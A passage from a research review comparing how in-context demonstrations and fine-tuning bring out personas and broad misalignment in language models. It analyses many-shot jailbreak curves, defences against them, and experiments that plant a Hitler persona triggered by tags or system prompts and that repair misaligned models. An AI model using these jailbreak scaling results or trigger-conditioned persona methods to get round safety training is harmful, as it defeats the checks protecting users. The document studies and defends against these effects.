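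To see how much each route depends on its shared component, they tested the model with only that component, then with everything else. The table gives the share of each route's own gain that remained, for the traits (such as answering in French) and the transformations (such as copying the input).

| Intervention | Demonstrations, traits | Demonstrations, transformations | LoRA, traits | LoRA, transformations |
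|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the shared component | 64% | 46% | 87% | 89% |
| Remove the shared component | −25% | −2% | 43% | 62% |
| Remove a random vector of the same length | 15% | 14% | not reported | not reported |

A negative figure means the model did worse than with no adaptation. With only the shared component, demonstrations lost more of their gain than LoRA did, which suggests the effect of demonstrations depends more on the particular query. This agrees with the contrast Dherin and colleagues drew between a prompt and a fixed weight update.

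The removal results look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. Removing a random vector of the same length also destroyed about 85% of the demonstrations' gain, so most of the damage came from the size of the intervention. This may be because the demonstrations' shared component at each layer includes changes carried forward from earlier layers, so subtracting it at every layer removes some of the same change repeatedly. For LoRA, Gröger and colleagues avoided this problem by removing only what the adapter adds at each weight matrix.

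A gentler version on four classification and question-answering tasks, in which the researchers chose the vector's strength separately for each case, gives better evidence. Removing the demonstrations' shared component left 39% of their gain, whereas removing a random vector left 80%. The direction therefore matters to the effect of demonstrations. The results also confirm that it is not enough, since the shared component alone kept 42% of the demonstrations' gain and 83% of LoRA's.

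The pooled result for traits also has problems. Two traits, the pirate and the critic, lower the average. Both were scored by word overlap, and on both, demonstrations scored below the original model when only their shared component was kept. Among the five models in which demonstrations raised the trait score by more than 0.5, the fraction of the gain that remained with the shared component alone ranged from 16% in Llama-3.1-8B's base model to 66% in Qwen3.6-27B.

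### Different at first, more alike later

Gröger and colleagues found that the shared components of the two routes, demonstrations and LoRA, point in almost unrelated directions. They divided each model's layers into ten groups, and on traits and transformations the median cosine similarity was at most 0.04 in every group.

However, LoRA's shared component is the vector it adds at each layer, while the demonstrations' shared component is the total change accumulated up to that layer. Even two identical routes could therefore look quite different in late layers. For example, if each of 25 layers adds a vector of the same length, all perpendicular to each other, and later layers carry them forward unchanged, the last vector has a similarity of only 1/√25 = 0.2 to the total. But in the first layer the added vector and the total are the same, so this mismatch cannot explain why the similarity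 is close to zero there too.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning has a general effect unrelated to the behaviour taught. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each to show a different trait, and measured the shift in each copy's activations on 50 neutral prompts. Every pair of shifts had a positive similarity, even for traits with opposite effects on behaviour, and a common component made up about half the length of each shift. Such a component would reduce the similarity between the shifts from fine-tuning and from demonstrations, but not enough to explain the difference. If half the length of both shifts were unrelated to the trait and the rest matched perfectly, their similarity would still be about 0.7.

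Gröger and colleagues got a different result when they compared the full changes in activations. The changes from demonstrations and from LoRA's shared component grew more alike from layer to layer. About nine-tenths of the way through the model, their similarity was 0.43 on traits and 0.53 on transformations. On the four ordinary tasks, the similarity between demonstrations and LoRA rose from 0.00 in the earliest layers to 0.74 in the last.

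As a baseline for these figures, the shift adapter and LoRA, trained on the same answers, had similarities of 0.77 on traits and 0.66 on transformations at the same depth. On traits, demonstrations were therefore clearly less similar to LoRA than the shift adapter was, but on transformations they were only somewhat less similar. LoRA learned from 160 answers while the prompt held four, so some of the remaining gap may come from the amount of data.

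These results mostly concern one of the three senses of sameness set out earlier, the direction of the shift in activations. Demonstrations and LoRA enter the model differently but lead to partly similar states. Skianis and Likas found the same pattern with word pairs. Similar late states do not establish a common cause, because the last layers prepare the next token. Two runs that are both about to produce a French word will resemble each other there, however they got there.

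The results are also better evidence about styles than about characters. A model can answer in French or in bullet points without any belief about the speaker's values. Only the pirate and the critic resemble personas, and the word-overlap score measures them poorly. The experiment used only four demonstrations, far fewer than many of the experiments on harmful behaviour. It is therefore evidence against the claim that demonstrations and fine-tuning always work alike, but it does not show whether they use the same representation of a harmful speaker.

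### Different prompts also take different paths

Prompts do not all work in the same way, which weakens a difference in early layers as evidence that weight updates play a special role. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of prompting for the same task, such as giving the model several countries with their capitals or just telling it to name the capital.

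Researchers compared the effects of demonstrations and instructions on attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step. For each kind of prompt, they identified the 20 heads that did most to restore the correct answer when the prompt itself gave no useful information about the task. The two sets had only seven heads in common in two models with 3 billion weights, and four in two models with 8 billion. Within the common heads, the activations from the two kinds of prompt became more similar in later layers.

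This resembles the relationship between demonstrations and LoRA, although no weights were changed. Davidson and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the important heads to make one vector for demonstrations and another for instructions. Adding both vectors to the model usually improved accuracy more than adding either one alone. In some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the improvement came from adding a larger vector rather than from additional information.

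Even if demonstrations and fine-tuning begin differently, the important distinction may be whether the model has to infer the task from the prompt, rather than whether the prompt or the weights change. With demonstrations, the model must work out what the examples have in common. An instruction states this directly, and fine-tuning builds it into the weights. Comparing all three on one task could show whether LoRA is closer to instructions than to demonstrations.

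Researchers already have some candidate attention heads to compare for emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far they moved the original model's activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies.

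They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% after medical training, from 50.7% to 12.5% after financial training and from 41.7% to 11.1% after sports training. Replacing randomly chosen heads from the same layers left average rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, but all three drops were larger than chance would explain.

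The outputs of the three common heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved these outputs from one misaligned copy to another, the replacements had 59 to 119% of the original outputs' effect on the preference for misaligned answers. But this may not hold across different formats, because all three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues found matching misalignment directions only between datasets in similar formats. The experiment also didn't include a prompted model, so we don't know whether harmful demonstrations depend on these heads too.

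### Similar side effects in one model but not in another

If both routes move the same persona representation, bringing out one trait should have similar side effects on other traits with either route. Hunter and colleagues tested this with 24 traits, including narcissism, cooperation and claims to be conscious. For each trait, they gave the model eight demonstrations or fine-tuned it on 50 examples, then measured all the other traits.

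In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which has had no assistant training, the side effects of demonstrations and fine-tuning on other traits were strongly correlated, at 0.67. This supports the idea that both methods rely on a common set of links between traits. In the instruction-tuned version, the correlation was only 0.16, which shows that the two methods can change the rest of a model's character quite differently even when they target the same trait.

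A general effect of fine-tuning may explain part of this contrast. In the instruction-tuned model, training on almost any trait moved behaviour back towards that of the base model, as if it undid some of the instruction tuning. Demonstrations don't change the weights, so they may not have this effect, and the base model has no instruction tuning to undo. But system prompts don't change the weights either, and in two instruction-tuned models their side effects had a correlation of 0.58 with those of fine-tuning. Something about the demonstrations themselves must therefore also contribute.

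The demonstrations may have been too weak. In the instruction-tuned model, they failed to produce the intended trait clearly in six of the 24 cases. Hunter and colleagues left these cases out, but they ran each condition only once, and small effects in the remaining cases would still be noisy. Repeating the comparison with more demonstrations, chosen so that both routes produce the intended trait equally strongly, would show whether the difference remains. Subtracting the average side effect of fine-tuning on unrelated traits would show how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning's general effect.

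### Removing the subspace while the model reads demonstrations

The two routes can produce similar directions and side effects through different causes. A stronger test would use the subspace that Nadaf extracted before fine-tuning, but remove it while the model processes harmful demonstrations. Researchers would first find how many of the harmful training examples, placed in the original model's prompt, cause about as much broad misalignment as fine-tuning does. They would then rerun the model on the same prompt with the subspace removed.

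Researchers should compare the result with the 36% reduction that Nadaf got from removing the subspace after training. The complete drop from removing it during training is a less suitable benchmark, because that model never had the subspace available while learning. Timing also matters for demonstrations. Researchers could remove the subspace only from the demonstrations' tokens, to test whether the model needs it to learn from them, or only from the question and answer, to test whether the model needs it to act on what it has learned.

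The experiment would need controls for general damage. A random subspace should have the same number of directions and carry a similar share of the model's normal activity, which Nadaf's control did not. The model should also still learn harmless tasks from demonstrations, such as producing opposites, and play harmless characters. If it lost these abilities too, a drop in misalignment would be weak evidence about harmful personas.

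If the model still learned harmless tasks and characters, and misalignment fell by about as much as it does in the fine-tuned model, both routes would depend on the same persona directions, despite their different effects in early layers. This would be good evidence for a common cause, although other causes could still contribute to each route. If misalignment disappeared in the model given demonstrations but fell only partly in the fine-tuned model, the persona directions would be essential for prompting to cause misalignment, while fine-tuning would have added other ways to produce it.

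If misalignment did not fall at all under demonstrations, that would seriously weaken the claim of a common cause, at least for this subspace. Nadaf built the subspace by describing speakers in system prompts, so it should detect a prompted persona better than a trained one.

Researchers should also measure whether, with the subspace removed, the model still gives bad advice in the demonstrations' own field. If it did, but its answers to other questions became harmless, the subspace would be responsible for the behaviour spreading to other topics and not for the bad advice within the field. Nadaf's training experiment could not separate the two effects, because removing the subspace eliminated both. They might be separable with demonstrations, since the model can copy a narrow pattern from the prompt without adopting a character.

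## What happens when the two routes are combined or opposed

On the shared-belief view, training and demonstrations both shift a persona's log-odds. If so, their effects should add or cancel, as Bigelow and colleagues found for steering and demonstrations. Each demonstration should then shift the log-odds by as much after training as before. Researchers can test this using only the model's answers.

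### Safety training and the many-shot curve

Many-shot jailbreaks set the two routes against each other, because the demonstrations encourage the model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Anil and colleagues measured the many-shot curve at several stages of safety training, using both supervised training and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. In their law, NLL = C·n^(−α) + K, both kinds of training raised C, so harmful answers started out less likely. Neither lowered the exponent α, and the floor K did not shift significantly.

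With K = 0, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given NLL, L, is

n = (C/L)^(1/α).

Doubling C multiplies the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given negative log-likelihood (NLL) by 2^(1/α), which is four when α = 0.5. At that α, reaching an NLL of 1 (a probability of 37%) takes 64 demonstrations if C is 8, 256 if training raises C to 16, and 1,024 if training raises it to 32.

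Training aimed directly at these prompts gave the same result. Anil and colleagues trained a model to answer harmlessly after up to ten harmful demonstrations, then tested it with up to 30. Harmful answers became less likely when the prompt had few demonstrations, but the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning with similar prompts did not change the exponent either.

An unchanged slope looks like simple addition, but whether it is depends on how likely the behaviour already is. If z is the log-odds, the NLL of a yes-or-no answer is log(1 + e^(−z)). When the behaviour is likely, this is close to e^(−z), so the power law with K = 0 gives

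z ≈ α·log n − log C.

When the behaviour is likely, its log-odds z are a prior plus accumulated evidence, and doubling C lowers z by 0.69 for any number of demonstrations n. When the behaviour is unlikely, the NLL is close to −z. Lowering the prior would then add the same amount to the NLL at every n, whereas doubling C adds less as n grows. With α = 0.5, raising C from 8 to 16 adds 8 to the NLL after one demonstration but only 2 after sixteen.

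The measurements cannot distinguish adding a constant to the NLL from multiplying it by a factor. The NLL of the insulting answers, summed over all their tokens, lay roughly between 100 and 160, and in that range adding 10 and multiplying by 1.1 produce almost the same curve. The result is therefore compatible with addition in log-odds but does not establish it. Changing only the format of the dialogue also moved the starting point and left the slope largely unchanged, so a shift in the starting point is not specific to training.

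### Suppressing a behaviour and bringing it back

Arora and colleagues tested suppression and revival in their small models of five artificial random processes. They used further supervised or preference training to make the models favour one process, then put demonstrations of the other four in the prompt.

After light supervised training, demonstrations could revive the suppressed processes, because training had mostly changed the priors. Once training passed a threshold, nearly all the prior probability moved abruptly to the favoured process. Larger models needed more training to reach this threshold, although the per-example probabilities changed after about the same number of training examples at every size. Suppression may therefore be harder in larger models, but the largest model tested had only 114 million weights.

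Preference training lowered the per-example probabilities, even for the favoured process. P⁺ is the ceiling in Arora and colleagues' formula, so lowering it limits how far demonstrations can revive a behaviour, whereas changing the prior cannot impose that limit. All the formulas Arora and colleagues tried fitted worse as preference training continued.

Their formula also gives a different estimate of how many extra demonstrations are needed to overcome safety training. If each demonstration adds 0.5 to the log-odds and training lowers the prior log-odds by 5, reviving the behaviour takes ten extra demonstrations, whether it took 10 or 100 before. Under Anil and colleagues' law with α = 0.5, training that doubles C quadruples the number needed, from 10 to 40 or from 100 to 400. Researchers could compare the two laws by giving a model the same training against behaviours that originally need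 very different numbers of demonstrations.

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful behaviours had a lower fitted prior in the tuned version, but their fitted probability still approached its maximum with enough demonstrations. The researchers take this as evidence that instruction tuning changes only the prior, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of models and a formula that fits real models no better than alternative formulas do.

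*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that most persona effects kept their direction after training, but their sizes changed unevenly. A model could become more responsive to personas overall while becoming less responsive to one attribute. This is a reason to doubt that training only adds a constant to the log-odds of an answer, because a persona attribute would then shift those log-odds by the same amount before and after training. Allowing for the unevenness improved predictions on new questions, though only modestly.

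### Training that flattens the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that training can change the slope after all. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were prompts full of harmful demonstrations followed by an appropriate final answer, and others were ordinary conversations and number sequences. They then measured the NLL of harmful answers with up to 48 demonstrations.

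Before training, the negative log-likelihood fell as the number of demonstrations increased. Training flattened this curve on all four test sets, though it still sloped downward on one set of harmful requests. For insults, the slope on logarithmic axes went from −0.013 to 0.001, which is practically flat. The model still learned a harmless task from demonstrations as well as before, so the training had not disabled in-context learning in general.

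In the belief formula, this is a fall in γ, the weight of each demonstration, rather than in the prior b. Bayes' rule may explain this. A harmful demonstration is evidence for a compliant assistant only if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under the alternative. Ackerman and Panickssery's training set contained many conversations in which harmful answers come before a good one. After such training, both hypotheses predict the harmful demonstrations about equally well, so these no longer favour either. The model could still be updating a belief, but the training and prompt terms would not simply add, because the training has changed what the demonstrations are evidence for.

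Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their result and that of Anil and colleagues to the varied dialogue formats in their own training set. The length of the training prompts may also matter. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with up to 65 demonstrations, more than any of their test prompts contained, whereas Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30. A model may learn to resist only prompts of the lengths it was trained on. Ackerman and Panickssery accept that the curve could start to fall beyond 48 demonstrations, which was about as many as their model's context window could hold.

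A prompt may also reduce the weight of demonstrations. Anil and colleagues tested two defences against prompts with 205 harmful demonstrations. Putting examples of refusals first lowered the success rate for deceptive content only from 61% to 54%, or by 0.3 in log-odds. Written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it from 61% to 2%, or by 4.3 in log-odds. The refusals may act as a small amount of contrary evidence, while the warnings tell the model how to treat all the demonstrations. To check this, researchers would need to measure whether the warnings make the success rate rise more slowly as demonstrations are added or only lower the whole curve.

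### Ordinary answers against a trained persona

Berczi and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement by using training to produce a persona and demonstrations to remove it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, then filled its prompt with ordinary assistant answers, such as a reply that an AI has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two epochs of training, but only 14% after five.

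Berczi and colleagues take this as a sign that longer training makes the persona harder to shift. However, much the same pattern would appear if the effects of fine-tuning and in-context examples simply added in log-odds, because the curve relating probability to log-odds is S-shaped and flattens near the top. Suppose lost alignment is proportional to the probability of the persona, which was 71% after two epochs and 99% after five. Recovering 68% of the loss after two epochs then means lowering the probability from 71% to 23%, a fall of 2.1 in log-odds. The same fall from 99% leaves the probability at 92%, which recovers only 7% of the loss.

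The observed 14% is higher, but the 99% is uncertain. Addition predicts a recovery of 27% if the true rate was 95%, and about 1% if it was 99.8%. The ordinary answers may therefore have carried the same weight after five epochs as after two. This assumes that both prompts contained the same number of ordinary answers.

Another result from the experiment fits addition less well. After one or two epochs of training, putting four or eight ordinary answers in the prompt made the model more likely to identify as Hitler, and only larger numbers made it less likely. Under simple addition, contrary evidence should lower the probability from the start. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer format resembles the training data, which brings out the persona before the content of the answers counteracts it. After five epochs the rate was already 99%, so a similar rise would be hard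 to see. Researchers could test this explanation by using the same format for questions and answers unrelated to identity.

Demonstrations of a trained behaviour can also make it less likely. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied the open model Tülu3, which had learned to reject true statements about inventions when their wording resembled part of its training data. Adding demonstrations of such rejections weakened the habit, as did adding unrelated text or demonstrations of correct acceptance. Longer additions generally had more effect. The model had apparently learned to reject these statements only when no conversation came before them.

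Some of the reversal of the Hitler persona could come from having any additional text in the prompt. A control with unrelated text of equal length would show how much the content of the ordinary answers contributes.

### Personas behind a tag

Berczi and colleagues also tested whether a model can keep different beliefs for different contexts, starting with prompting alone. Their prompt mixed the Hitler facts, marked with a tag, with an equal number of untagged assistant answers. Llama identified as Hitler almost every time when the question had the tag, but stayed closer to the ordinary assistant when it did not. Swapping the tags reversed the pattern. Kim and colleagues likewise report that a formatting instruction can control when a persona appears.

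Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on tagged Hitler facts and ordinary untagged answers built the same link into its weights. When asked tagged questions, the model identified as Hitler 60% of the time. Ordinary assistant answers lowered this to 0% when they carried the tag and raised it to 72% when they didn't.

If each rate comes from 100 answers, as in Berczi and colleagues' other tests, the tagged answers lowered the log-odds by at least about 3.7, while the untagged ones raised them by 0.5. A single belief cannot explain why the tag makes such a large difference, and they conclude that the model has separate beliefs for tagged and untagged contexts.

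Separate beliefs explain why untagged answers did not weaken the persona, but if the two beliefs were independent, the rate should have stayed at 60% instead of rising. Ordinary untagged answers may have strengthened the persona by confirming the rule the model learned in training, that only tagged questions should be answered as Hitler. The rise may also be due to chance. With 100 answers per condition, a difference of 12 points or more would occur about 7% of the time even if the true rate had not changed.

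Berczi and colleagues' equation could allow for contexts by giving evidence a weight that depends on where it appears:

log-odds in context s = b_s + Δ_s + Σ w_st·E_t.

Here b_s is the prior in context s, Δ_s is the shift from training and E_t is the evidence from demonstrations in context t. The equation reduces to simple addition if every weight w_st is 1 and the other terms are the same in all contexts. If evidence counts only in its own context, each context has a separate belief. In the tag experiment, untagged evidence had a weight close to zero or slightly negative for tagged questions. Zhao and colleagues found that behaviour trained under an unusual system prompt tends to stay confined to it, which suggests that Δ_s also varies with context. However, the extended equation could fit almost any result unless there is a way to predict the weights in advance.

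How closely a prompt's wording matches the training prompts can matter more than what it means. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts about Hitler marked with a tag and on ordinary answers, under a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The resulting models gave their name as Hitler nearly every time with that system prompt, but almost never without it, even when the question had the tag.

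They also gave this name at substantial rates under a system prompt telling them never to adopt unexpected characters. That instruction should discourage the persona, but the prompt shares most of its words with the one used in training. This supports the opposing view that a trained response spreads to inputs resembling the training data. The rates varied widely between training runs, and after training with a different system prompt, the persona returned only under prompts very similar to that one.

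### Repair by harmless examples

Further training can also remove a trained behaviour. Wang and colleagues used secure code to retrain a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples, though they give the number as 120), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

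Addition predicts the direction of the effect, but if 140 harmless examples can undo the effect of 6,000 insecure programs, each harmless example must count for far more than each insecure program. That is possible, since insecure code may be only weak evidence of a malicious speaker, and the later insecure examples may have added little. The repair also worked across fields, as it did for Askin and colleagues, which again favours a shared belief.

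Differences in answer length may explain some rapid repairs. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and training on risky advice could misalign the model again. This does not show that length explains Wang and colleagues' result, which involved a different model and different data, but repair experiments need to control for it.

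Even a successful repair can be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues tested a broader set of bad behaviours, some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Training in another field apparently did more to stop the misalignment from spreading than to remove the original habit of writing insecure code, so a single number for the log-odds of a malicious speaker cannot describe both changes.

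Dubiński and colleagues found traces of misalignment after a much longer repair, in which they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. On the eight standard questions, almost no answers were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data, the rate was about ten times higher. That was only 0.41%, or about ten of the 2,400 answers from three training runs, so most of the misalignment had disappeared here too.

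Mixing the two kinds of data in one training set made the difference between contexts much larger. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. The model had learned to behave differently depending on the prompt. If training examples simply added up to one belief, the harmless data should have reduced misalignment about equally in both contexts.

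Dubiński and colleagues' results also qualify the finding from Betley and colleagues' control experiment, in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the questions came with a similar educational explanation. An innocent reason for the code may therefore have confined the misalignment to similar requests without preventing it. In GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

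Tags in a prompt can also link a persona to a context, but only a link in the weights can go unnoticed until a prompt triggers it.

It is also unclear whether harmless training removes the earlier shift or only outweighs it on ordinary questions. Researchers could test this by giving a repaired model and the original model increasing numbers of insecure-code demonstrations. If the effects of training and prompting add, two models with the same starting log-odds should need the same number of demonstrations to become misaligned. If the repaired model needed fewer, the first round of training would still be affecting its response to these demonstrations, even though the effect no longer shows on the standard questions.
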